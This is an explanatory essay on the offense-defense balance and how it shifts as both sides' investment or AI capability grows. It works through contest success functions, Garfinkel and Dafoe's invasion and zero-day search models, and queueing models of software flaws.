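# How the offense-defense balance shifts as both sides gain capability

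## What is the offense-defense balance, and how can it scale?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from international relations, describes how easy attack is relative to defense for a given objective, form of conflict and pair of opponents. The scholars who introduced it were thinking about conquering territory. In some periods a state could overrun a neighbor of about its own size, but in others, as on the Western Front in the First World War, enormous armies could barely move the front line. Later writers extended the idea to missiles, terrorism and, most of all, attacks on computer systems.

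Most of this literature treats the balance as a fixed property of an era and its technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether it also depends on how much the two sides invest. Their opening example is a pair of neighboring countries that both double their armies. The ratio between the armies stays the same, but invasion could still become easier or harder, because there is no general reason why the two increases should cancel.

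The AI version of the question replaces the armies with AI systems. If attackers and defenders both acquire steadily more capable AI, and the attacker keeps the same proportional lead, does that lead become more useful to the attacker over time, or less? The answer is relevant to the fear that one state, company or AI system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals completely. A lead that would have been enough early on may fall short later if growth on all sides helps defenders, while a modest lead may become enough if that growth helps attackers.

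### From Jervis to a ratio

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea systematically in 1978, though Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, notes that the intuition is older. Jervis wanted to explain the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. The dilemma's severity depends partly on whether a state can destroy an opponent's army and take its land more easily than it can defend its own land. Two states that only want to keep what they have can both arm without alarming each other much if defense is easier, but each has grounds to fear the other if attack is easier.

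Jervis used the offense-defense balance to cover two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state is better off striking or waiting, given the forces it already has. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for treating the second question as a separate concept, first-strike advantage, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. If both sides' air forces are parked in the open, whichever side strikes first gains a large advantage, even in a war where taking ground costs several times as much as holding it.

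In the 1990s, scholars turned the question about spending into a number. Sean Lynn-Jones, in a 1995 passage that Garfinkel and Dafoe quote, defined the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that the attacker needs for victory. If a state must spend $3 million to beat an opponent that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, suggested measuring either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. Van Evera also cautioned that conquest is almost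 never easier than defense in absolute terms, so a period of "offense dominance" is one in which conquest is easier than usual.

These authors cared about the balance because they thought it helped explain war. Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely, including opportunism, preemption, secrecy and faster arms races. James Fearon had argued that easy conquest ought to make leaders careful, because it raises the risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers in history who reasoned that way. Garfinkel and Dafoe take no side, and their question does not depend on which view is right.

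### What a fixed 3:1 takes for granted

Two terms help show the problem with Lynn-Jones's definition. Investment is what a side puts into a contest, measured in money, forces or capability. The required ratio is the smallest ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's at which the attacker achieves a stated goal.

Now suppose the required ratio is given only as 3:1. If $3 million just overcomes $1 million, then $6 million must just overcome $2 million, and $3 billion must just overcome $1 billion. Lynn-Jones gave no argument for this, but it follows from writing the balance as a single number. Anyone who accepts that number must also accept that doubling the two neighbors' armies changes nothing.

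Doubling both sides' resources can shift the balance between them, as a simple example from Garfinkel and Dafoe shows. If a defender has only enough money to wall off half its border, the attacker can walk around the end of the wall. With twice the money, the defender can close the whole border, and the attacker has to break through. The second half of the wall helps the defender far more than the first half did, so doubling the attacker's army may well not make up for it.

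The attack surface is all the points where an attack could succeed, which in the border example means every stretch of the border. Saturation is the state in which the defender covers all of these points as fully as possible. In software, the attack surface can consist of the flaws in a system's code. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, like a gap in the wall.

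Glaser and Kaufmann's wording avoids this difficulty, though they don't appear to remark on it. They define the ratio relative to the forces the defender has deployed, so the balance is a function of the defender's investment rather than a constant. Like Lynn-Jones's definition, theirs also simplifies by assuming that the attacker either wins or loses, and that the investments determine which. This suits some wars, but it fits a campaign of cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure poorly, because such a campaign could do a little damage or a great deal, depending partly on luck.

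### The success function

To get round both limits, Garfinkel and Dafoe start one step further back. They assume a rule that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. Economists call such a rule a contest success function; "success function" will do for short. In symbols,

E[S] = F(A, D)

where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, S is a measure of success, and E[S] is the expected value of S, the average over all the ways the contest might go. S can be the area of land captured, its economic value, or simply 1 for victory and 0 for defeat, in which case F is the probability of victory. A and D can be dollars, or Armored Division Equivalents (a count of forces that adjusts for their quality), or the welfare that each side gives up by investing. Lost welfare often matters most to a strategist but is hard to measure. Dollars are easier to count, and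 harder to connect to anything a strategist cares about.

An offense-defense balance is then a partial description of F, and there are two natural ways to extract one. The analyst can fix the success and ask for the ratio. For a chosen level of success S*, the required ratio is

r(D) = min{A : F(A, D) = S*} / D

that is, the smallest attacking investment that achieves S* against a defense of D, divided by D. A higher value means a harder attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the inverse, with D on top, so that a higher value means an easier attack, and they call it the ratio-for-success.

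Alternatively, the analyst can fix the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's and calculate the attacker's expected success. If the defender invests D and the attacker invests k times as much, the expected success is F(kD, D), which Garfinkel and Dafoe call success-from-a-ratio. Van Evera's chance of conquest with comparable resources is the special case in which k is 1 and success means conquest. His resource advantage is the required ratio.

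Both measures depend on D, so the balance can scale. Under offensive scaling, the balance shifts toward the attacker as both sides invest more, meaning that the required ratio falls or the attacker's success at a fixed ratio rises. Under defensive scaling, it shifts toward the defender. OD-scaling is offensive scaling at low investment followed by defensive scaling at high investment. The invented figures below give the investment an attacker would need under each pattern, with the required ratio in brackets.

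| Defender invests | Fixed balance | Offensive scaling | Defensive scaling | OD-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (3:1) | 3 (3:1) | 3 (3:1) | 3 (3:1) |
| 2 | 6 (3:1) | 5 (2.5:1) | 8 (4:1) | 4 (2:1) |
| 4 | 12 (3:1) | 8 (2:1) | 20 (5:1) | 16 (4:1) |

In every column, the attacker has to invest more when the defender invests more. Offensive scaling means only that the investment the attacker needs grows more slowly than the defender's. Garfinkel and Dafoe's two models, one of invasions and one of the search for software flaws, both produce the pattern in the last column, because growth at first lets attackers exploit gaps and eventually lets defenders close them.

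Whether growth on both sides favors the attacker can depend on how success, S, is defined, so a claim about scaling needs to specify it. Suppose that whenever two drone fleets are equal in number, one attacking drone in ten gets through. With 100 drones on each side, ten get through; with 1,000 on each side, a hundred do. If the attacker's goal is to sink a ship that can take twenty hits, growth helps the attacker. If the goal is to maximize the share of its drones that survive, growth makes no difference, because that share stays at one in ten.

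### Balance, power and direction

The outcome depends on how the required ratio, the force advantage an attacker needs, compares with the two opponents' relative power, the ratio of forces they actually have. Van Evera imagines a state that outnumbers its rival two to one, then suffers a reversal that leaves the rival outnumbering it two to one. If attackers need a 3:1 advantage, the reversal matters little, because neither state could conquer the other before and neither can now. If attackers need only 1.5:1, the rival can now conquer the state that could previously have conquered it. According to Blagden, theorists broadly agree that the balance is a separate variable from power and from skill. Those who find the concept useful add that a large enough disparity in resources can overwhelm the balance. For example, a required ratio of 3:1 would not protect a defender whose attacker has ten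 times its resources.

The balance at one moment doesn't show which way it is moving. Growth on both sides that lowers the required ratio from 6:1 to 4:1 is offensive scaling, even though the defender still has a large advantage. If the ratio instead rises from 1.1:1 to 1.5:1, that is defensive scaling, though attack is still fairly easy. Saying that AI "favors the offense" could mean that attack is now easy or that it is getting easier, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

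### How technology moves the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can shift an offense-defense balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computer networks did with cyber conflict. It can change the success function of an existing form of conflict, so that armies of the same size would fare differently. For example, machine guns and barbed wire are usually thought to have made an attacker's prospects much worse in the early twentieth century than in the mid-nineteenth. Or it can leave the success function unchanged and increase both sides' investments, by making countries richer or weapons cheaper and more powerful. Both sides then move to a different part of the same function, where the required ratio of investments may differ.

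Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is understandable that this third route has received much less attention than the others. The literature developed around ground invasions and often measured quantity by the number of soldiers, which better technology does not directly increase. Technology was also changing the success function at the same time, which made any effect of quantity alone hard to see.

*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), a shorter essay from the same year, borrows the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative changes. The first dreadnought, a new type of battleship, was a qualitative change in naval warfare, and the race that followed between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. A lead can also be in quantity or quality. A navy with thirty dreadnoughts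 against a rival's twenty leads in quantity because it has more of the same capability, while a navy with the only dreadnoughts leads in quality because it can do what its rival cannot. A success function with one number for each side works well for leads in quantity but handles leads in quality poorly, since the two sides are no longer investing in the same thing.

AI makes the third route important because software is cheap to copy. Once a program exists, running a thousand copies costs little more than the computing power, which has tended to get cheaper. An army cannot multiply its infantry this way. Garfinkel and Dafoe's two main examples are tools that search code for flaws and swarms of armed drones, which the defense analyst Paul Scharre has imagined numbering in the billions. In 2019 these were largely forecasts, and human testers still found flaws that automated tools missed. Lohn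 (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that some of AI's earliest and largest effects may appear in computer security, because the domain is entirely digital and has a tight feedback loop between training an AI system and using it.

Whether a better AI tool counts as a larger investment or as a change in the success function depends partly on how investment is measured. If A and D measure dollars spent, a better tool changes F, because each dollar achieves more. If they measure capability, such as flaws found per month, the same improvement raises A and D. Measuring capability is more useful for AI, as long as new systems do more of what old systems did. But a success function fitted to earlier contests may not apply when an AI finds a kind of flaw that no earlier tool could find. Garfinkel and Dafoe concede that AI's greatest effect on the balance might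 come from a qualitative change that nobody has foreseen. They study growth in quantity because they think its effects are easier to predict.

### Can anyone measure it?

Critics have long complained that the balance cannot be measured. Past forecasting failures give them some support, since most analysts before 1914 failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defense. Blagden reviews the dispute. Some scholars have replaced the ratio with more concrete measures, such as attacker casualties per defender or per unit of territory taken. Others tried to infer the balance from military hardware, assuming that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Keir Lieber rebutted that assumption by pointing out that defenders also need mobility to rush reserves to a threatened point, and attackers also need firepower to break a line before the reserves arrive.

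Blagden raises a more fundamental objection, that technology has no offensive or defensive character apart from the terrain where people use it and their skill in using it. The German army that seized France with relative ease in 1940 could not do the same across the English Channel. Technology also includes the knowledge of the people who make and handle it, so trying to isolate it from skill leaves nothing meaningful. Blagden still uses the concept of an offense-defense balance but gives it a smaller role. The balance affects whether a state that already has a motive for aggression thinks war is feasible, and it has to be assessed case by case.

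Slayton (2017) makes a similar argument about computer conflict in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. Attack and defense both get easier as an organization gets better at managing complex technology, and much of what looks like an offensive advantage comes from attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management. The main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Breaking into a network is cheap, but damaging the centrifuges took detailed knowledge of how Iran ran them. Little of that knowledge was on computers, so the attackers needed expensive and risky espionage to get it.

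Both sides in that episode also valued the outcome far above what they spent, which is why Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that any measurement should include the value of an operation as well as its cost. The required ratio leaves out value, so it shows what an attack would cost but not whether anyone would pay that much.

The usual reply is to define the balance narrowly. Slayton argues that it makes sense only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance. Once the objective and the opponents are fixed, geography and skill become factors that shape F rather than competing explanations. Glaser and Kaufmann think critics have exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. But their argument rests partly on the assumption, as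 Blagden reports, that states make the best use of the technology and geography they have, which leaves out much of what Slayton considers decisive.

Narrowing the definition makes the concept coherent, but the success function F is still hard to measure, because each war provides only one observation and is never repeated at a different size. Contests between computer systems are more promising, since an experimenter can rerun them with different budgets. The argument about scaling requires only the direction of change, which is easier to establish than F itself. Someone unsure whether an attacker needs two or four times the defender's forces can still be fairly sure that closing the last gap in a wall makes the attacker's job harder. That inference holds only if each side keeps using its resources about as well as before. If defenders acquire better tools faster than they learn to use them,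 F changes as investments grow, and the prediction can fail even if the original model was sound.

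## When does equal growth cancel out?

Economists who study contests often use a success function under which equal growth on both sides changes nothing. They call it the ratio form:

F(A, D) = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

F is the attacker's probability of winning, and m is a positive number that sets how much an advantage in investment matters. An attacker that invests twice as much as the defender wins two times in three if m is 1, and eight times in nine if m is 3. As m grows without limit, the probability that the side with the larger investment wins approaches 1.

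If both sides double their investments, A^m becomes 2^m × A^m and D^m becomes 2^m × D^m. The factor 2^m appears in every term and cancels, so the odds stay the same. The same happens if both sides triple their investments or multiply them by a thousand.

The required ratio is therefore a constant. Setting F equal to a chosen probability S* and solving gives

A/D = (S* / (1 − S*))^(1/m)

and the size of the defender's investment has dropped out. If m is 2, for instance, an attacker that wants a 90% chance of winning needs a 3:1 advantage, whether the defender has spent $1 million or $1 billion. Lynn-Jones's habit of writing the balance as a single number is correct in a world where the ratio form holds.

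Even when equal growth cancels out, one side can have a large advantage. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) describes a version of the contest function that gives each side's investment a weight to represent a natural advantage. If m is 1 and the defender's investment counts three times as much as the attacker's, an attacker that matches the defender's spending wins one time in four, no matter how much both spend.

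Jia and colleagues suggest that the ratio form is probably popular because it is easy to analyze. Its wide use is therefore weak evidence that equal growth cancels out in real conflicts.

### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set out an alternative, the difference form, in which the odds depend on how far one side's investment exceeds the other's:

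F(A, D) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

The number k sets how sensitive the outcome is to the gap. The two forms can give similar results for a small contest but completely different results for a large one. In the table, the attacker always invests 10% more than the defender, and m and k are both 1.

| Attacker invests | Defender invests | Attacker's chance, ratio form | Attacker's chance, difference form |
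|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 11 | 10 | 52% | 73% |
| 110 | 100 | 52% | over 99.99% |

Under the difference form, growth at a fixed ratio favors whichever side spends more. If the defender had the 10% lead, the attacker's chance would fall from 48% to 27% and then almost to zero as both budgets grew. If the two sides spend the same amount, the odds are even at every scale.

This makes it awkward to say whether the difference form produces offensive or defensive scaling, because the same success function can produce either, depending on the chance of winning the attacker wants. With k at 1, an attacker that wants a 90% chance needs to invest about 2.2 units more than the defender, however much the defender invests. That is 3.2 times the defender's investment when the defender has 1 unit, but only 1.02 times when the defender has 100, which is offensive scaling. An attacker that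 accepts a 10% chance can invest about 2.2 units less than the defender. It needs 0.78 times the defender's investment when the defender has 10 units and 0.98 times when the defender has 100, which is defensive scaling.

The two forms correspond to different assumptions about luck. Jia and colleagues show that both can come from a contest in which effort and chance together determine each side's performance, and the better performance wins. If chance multiplies effort, the result is the ratio form for suitable distributions of luck. The effect of luck then grows in proportion to effort, so a 10% lead gives the same chance of winning at any scale. If chance is added to effort, the result can be the difference form. The effect of luck then stays the same size while a 10% lead grows with effort, so luck that could easily erase a lead of 0.1 has little effect on a lead of 10.

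Under the ratio form, a side that invests nothing loses everything to an opponent that invests anything. Hirshleifer thought this was too harsh for real struggles, where the loser often keeps something. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference form would fit better where there are refuges, information is poor and the winning side gets tired.

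Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, found no agreement among researchers on whether the difference form or the ratio form is closer to the truth, and gave an example that makes both look doubtful. Suppose two fighters face one, and the smaller side then gains 999 more. Under the difference form, the larger side keeps its old odds by also adding 999, making 1,001 against 1,000. Under the ratio form, it has to add 1,998, making 2,000 against 1,000. The difference form seems odd because one extra fighter matters as much between forces of about a thousand as it does in a fight of two against one. The ratio form is doubtful because a two-to-one advantage might be worth more to a large army than to a pair of fighters, if large forces can make better use of their numbers.

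Hwang proposes a family of functions with the ratio form at one end and the difference form at the other. For functions in between, growth at a fixed ratio still favors the larger side, though its advantage increases more slowly than under the difference form.

### Head starts and fixed costs

Equal growth can change the odds even in a contest that looks like the ratio form, if one side has an advantage that doesn't come from its effort. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) gives an example with three contestants who put in efforts of 2, 1 and 0. Each also gets a head start worth 1, and each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total. The strongest contestant has 3 of the 6 points, or a chance of 1/2. Doubling everyone's effort raises this to 5/9, because the head starts don't double.

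The same arithmetic applies to a defender behind a mountain range. Suppose the mountains are worth one unit of defensive investment, so the attacker's chance of winning is A / (A + D + 1). The attacker wins 33% of the time with one unit invested on each side, 48% with ten, and almost half the time with a hundred. This offensive scaling happens because the mountains matter less as the armies grow. If the attacker had the head start, perhaps because it chose the moment to strike, growth would erode that advantage and favor the defender.

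The possibility of a draw can have a similar effect. Jia and colleagues explain that one way to model draws is to add nature as a third contestant whose effort never changes, and to call the contest a draw whenever nature wins. Draws then become rarer as both real contestants grow. If a draw counts as a failure for the attacker, growth on both sides again helps the attacker.

Whether equal growth cancels out can also depend on whether it is measured in money or capability. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) includes a remark that scaling both sides' output equally can leave a contest unchanged even when scaling the effort behind that output does not. A fixed start-up cost is enough to cause this. Suppose each side has to spend $1 million on a factory before it can build any drones, and every further million buys the same number. An attacker with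 $3 million and a defender with $2 million will have drones in a ratio of 2:1. If both budgets double, the ratio falls to 5:3. The attacker has then lost ground even if only the ratio of drones matters in battle, although its budget is still one and a half times the defender's.

Cancellation also requires both sides to have the same exponent. If the attacker's chance of success is A / (A + D²), equal investments of 1 give even odds, but equal investments of 10 give the attacker only about a 9% chance, because the defender gets increasing returns from investment and the attacker does not. Attack and defense that are evenly matched today may therefore not stay so after both have grown tenfold.

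### When both sides speed up

AI may also make both sides faster. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this for software by treating a system's open flaws as a queue. Flaws join the queue when someone creates or discovers them, and leave when the defender patches them or an attacker exploits them. The defender patches at a constant rate, while attackers succeed more often when they have more open flaws to choose from.

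In the example, five new flaws appear per unit of time and there are enough defenders to patch 2.5. AI then multiplies the relevant rates by four, either for both sides or for attackers alone. When only attackers use AI, new flaws still arrive four times as fast and attackers exploit them four times as readily, but patching doesn't speed up. The model gives the number of open flaws as a percentage of a reference level.

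| | New flaws per unit of time | Patching capacity | Average open flaws | Successful exploits per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 42.48% | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 42.48% | 8.24 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 80.54% | 13.23 |

When everything speeds up equally, the number of open flaws does not change, and any given flaw is as likely as before to be exploited before someone patches it. But if everything happens four times as fast, four times as many attacks succeed each month. When only the attackers speed up, the number of open flaws nearly doubles and successful exploits rise more than sixfold.

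The parameters are illustrative, and the exploit figures look too low. In a steady state, flaws must be patched or exploited as fast as they arrive. With five arrivals and 2.06 exploits, defenders would have to patch 2.94 flaws, which is more than their capacity of 2.5. Subtracting patching capacity from arrivals gives at least 2.5 exploits without AI, 10 with AI on both sides and 17.5 with AI for attackers only. The pattern is the same, but falling behind harms defenders slightly more.

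Whether the equal speed-up has shifted the balance depends on the measure of success. An attacker still exploits the same share of flaws, so it has gained nothing by that measure. But a hospital that can recover from two break-ins a month, and now suffers eight, is much worse off because its ability to recover has not sped up with the rest of the contest.

The result also depends on new flaws arriving faster. If AI quadrupled the speed of both exploitation and patching while new flaws still arrived at five per unit of time, the defender would benefit greatly. Defenders could patch ten flaws in the time that five arrived. In the same model, there would then be less than one open flaw on average, and fewer than 0.1 successful exploits per unit of time.

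A later model from an overlapping team shows how an apparently equal speed-up can hurt defenders. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds a crowd of attackers that can grow around each flaw while it stays open. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than their spare patching capacity can clear the queue. In a numerical example, attack and defense get the same boost from AI, and the crowd ends up growing faster than defenders can find flaws. Multiplying every rate in the model by the same number could not have caused this, because both sides of each comparison would have grown equally. Some part of the process must have lagged behind, as repair does in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), where faster discovery of flaws runs into a limited capacity to fix them.

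### What has to stay fixed

In all these cases, equal growth shifts the balance when something that matters to the contest does not grow with it. In the difference form, that fixed quantity is how far luck can swing the result. In the other examples, it is a mountain range, the cost of a factory, the rate at which new flaws appear or a hospital's capacity to recover. If these had grown in proportion, the odds would have stayed the same. The fixed quantity is harder to see when the two sides have different exponents. It is then the level of investment at which they are evenly matched.

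In the example of two neighboring countries that double their armies, the length of the border stays fixed. If the border doubled too, the number of soldiers per mile would not change. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and software flaws both similarly assume that the size of the attack surface is fixed. If it grew in step with both sides' investments, the attacker's success per point of attack surface would stay constant, so by that measure the offense-defense balance would not shift in either model.

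The time people need to make decisions may also stay the same as both sides gain capability. Suppose an intruder's software needs 60 minutes to do serious damage to a network. The defender's software needs 20 minutes to detect the intrusion, and a manager then takes 10 minutes to approve a shutdown, so the defender stops the attack with 30 minutes to spare. If AI makes the software on both sides ten times as fast, the attack takes 6 minutes and detection takes 2, but the manager still takes 10, so the shutdown comes 6 minutes too late. In this example, the defender wins only if the software speeds up by less than a factor of four. Letting software approve the shutdown would remove the manager's delay, but false alarms could then shut down the network.

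A quantity that stays fixed while both sides grow can favor either side. A border of fixed length eventually helps the defender, once it has enough troops to cover it, while a fixed delay in the defender's decisions helps the attacker. A real contest may contain several such quantities with opposite effects, and which one matters most may change as both sides grow.

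## Why might growth help attackers first and defenders later?

Garfinkel and Dafoe used two small models to derive OD-scaling, in which growth helps attackers first and defenders later. One model describes armies on a border, and the other describes people searching software for flaws.

### Breaking through a line

The invasion model simplifies an older idea. In 1960 the military theorist B. H. Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a certain density of troops along a front. Below that density an attacker can mass its forces at a weak point and break through, so larger armies on both sides could help the defender. In 1991 Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a detailed model of this, with several dozen parameters. It too predicted OD-scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted to isolate the cause, so they kept only five quantities:

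- A and D are the sizes of the attacking and defending forces.
- N is the number of points on the front where an attack could come.
- B is the local advantage the attacker needs. To break through at a point, it must have more than B times as many troops there as the defender. A traditional rule of thumb puts B at 3, because troops advancing in the open are easier to hit than troops behind cover.
- M is the largest force that either side can usefully put at one point. Beyond it, troops get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery.

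The measure of the attacker's success is the size of the force that gets past the line, because a larger force can take more territory or do more damage to the remaining defenders from behind.

The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so its best plan is to spread its forces evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker instead concentrates its forces, putting M at one point, then M at another, until it runs out of troops. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.

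Wherever it attacks, the attacker loses B units for each defending unit, and whatever remains gets through. Adding up all the points gives

E[S] = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)), for i from 1 to N

where aᵢ = max(0, min(M, A − M(i − 1))) is the attacking force at point i. This expression fills the points in order. Point 1 gets up to M troops, point 2 gets up to M of those that are left, and so on.

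Suppose the front has 10 points, the attacker needs a 2:1 advantage to break through, and each side can put at most 1 unit at a point. If both sides have 1 unit, the defender spreads its unit evenly, with 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 there, and gets 0.8 through. If both sides have 2 units, the attacker can strike at two points, but it loses 0.4 at each.

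| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Total force that gets through | Share of attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Once the defender has 5 units, no attack can succeed. The attacker can bring at most 1 unit to any point, however large its army, and the half unit defending that point is just enough to stop it.

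The curve is bumpy between whole numbers. With 2.5 units on each side, only 1 unit gets through, because the attacker's leftover half unit achieves nothing against the 0.25 defenders at a third point. So even in this simple model, a little growth can shift the balance against the larger trend.

The last column shows that the defender's growth hurts the attacker from the beginning. More troops get through at first only because the attacker sends more. Measured by the share of the attacker's army that gets through, the scaling is defensive throughout.

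Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies spread false information about where they would land, so the Germans had to cover many plausible sites. The Allies outnumbered the Germans at the beaches they chose, but suffered several times as many casualties because landing from the sea is hard. They also seem to have been close to the limit on how many troops they could usefully concentrate on the beaches, with congestion on Sword Beach in particular. The Germans could have defended every site they thought plausible if both sides had had much larger forces. If both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims. These outcomes are guesses, so they illustrate the model but don't test it.

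France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend the line along its border with Belgium, and Germany's successful plan in 1940 depended on that gap. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for leaving the line incomplete. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible that the defense would have done noticeably better with twice the resources on both sides. This assumes that France would have spent the extra money on the missing stretch.

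### Searching for the same flaws

In the software model, the attacker is anyone trying to acquire zero-days in a system, and the defender is everyone who wants to patch it. The system has N flaws, and nobody adds new ones during the period in question. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. The two sides search independently, so knowing what one side has found gives no clue to what the other has found. The expected number of zero-days is then

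E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed, which is also the chance that a given flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day.

With 10 flaws and equal effort, the average number of zero-days peaks at 2.5, when each side finds half the flaws. The last column of the table gives the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day, assuming each side finds exactly the number of flaws shown.

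| Flaws found by each side | Average zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

If each side has found five of ten flaws, the attacker has no zero-day only if both found the same five. There are 252 ways to choose five flaws out of ten, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 252. As both sides go from five flaws to nine, the defender's progress barely affects an attacker that needs only one way in. Once the defender finds the tenth flaw, the attacker has no zero-days left.

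Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, reports a similar theoretical argument by Ross Anderson that many flaws that are each hard to find favor the attacker, because finding one is easier than finding them all.

Rescorla argues, as Garfinkel and Dafoe describe it, that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaws as the defender, so the defender's search does little to reduce the attacker's supply of zero-days. The same holds in their model as long as both sides have found only a small share of the flaws. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker expects 9.9 zero-days. If each side finds 20, the attacker expects 19.6. Doubling what both sides find nearly doubles the attacker's supply, and growth keeps helping the attacker until each side has found 500.

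More zero-days help only attackers who can exploit them. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit. If so, finding more flaws might do little for attackers at first, and defenders would have to greatly reduce the supply before attacks became rarer. AI that helps attackers exploit flaws they already know about could matter more than AI that finds new ones.

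### Four conditions for the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a more general model to explain why both models show OD-scaling. In this model, the attack surface consists of separate points. Each side invests to gain coverage of some of these points, up to a maximum at each. A local success function gives the attacker's success at each point, and another rule combines the local results into overall success. OD-scaling follows if four conditions hold.

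| Condition | Meaning | In the invasion model | In the software model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local defense superiority | The attacker gains almost nothing at a point the defender fully covers | A full-strength defender can stop a full-strength attacker | A flaw that both sides find is not a zero-day |
| Saturation | With enough investment, the defender fully covers every point | The front has a limited number of points, each with limited room | The system has a limited number of flaws |
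| Gap exploitation | At some lower investment, the attacker is likely to have much more coverage than the defender at some point and to gain from it | The attacker masses its troops while the defender spreads out | The two searches turn up different flaws |
| Aggregative success | Overall success is near zero if success at every point is near zero, but not if the attacker does well at even one point | Overall success is the total force that gets through | Overall success is the total number of zero-days |

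An attacker that invests nothing achieves nothing, so overall success starts at zero. As investments grow, gap exploitation means that the attacker succeeds at some point of attack, and aggregative success means that this makes overall success substantial. At saturation, local defense superiority brings success at every point of attack close to zero, so overall success is close to zero too. Overall success therefore rises and then falls.

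The invasion and software models' formulas give the same results when the attacker only has to match the defender's concentration (B = 1), forces come in whole units, and each point has a maximum of one unit. At equal forces of 1, 2 and 3, the force getting through is then 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1, the same as the software model's averages. With a larger B, the force getting through starts to decline at a lower force level. At the traditional 3:1 ratio, nothing gets through our 10-point front once each side has 3.33 units.

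If B were only 0.5, the defense would lack local superiority, and even a fully covered point would let half the attackers through. The force getting past the line would grow to 5 units when both sides had 10, and stay there however much both sides grew after that. A defense may also never reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense ever could, but they think defense by drone swarms might.

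Aggregative success is a stronger assumption than it may appear, because small chances of success can add up across many points of attack. If one attack in a thousand still succeeds against a saturated defense, an attacker that can try 10,000 points can expect ten successes. A near-zero success rate at each point is enough to protect a short front, but it may not be enough for a system with millions of possible lines of attack.

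The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The invasion model itself reaches zero when the defender has only half the maximum at each point, well before saturation. OD-scaling can also occur in a contest without an attack surface. Suppose the defender has a mountain range worth one unit of investment and gets increasing returns, so that the attacker's chance of winning is A / (A + D² + 1). At equal investments (A = D) of 0.1, 1 and 10, that chance is 9%, 33% and 9%. Growth first helps the attacker by making the mountains less important, but then the defender's increasing returns bring the attacker's chance back down.

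### Harder searches and shared discoveries

In an appendix, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider relaxing each model's assumptions. They report that the basic mechanism of the invasion model stays intact with reinforcements and a more realistic rule for casualties. They conclude the same about the software model when effort has diminishing returns or the two sides' discoveries overlap more than chance would predict. But these changes can greatly affect when the decline comes and how steep it is.

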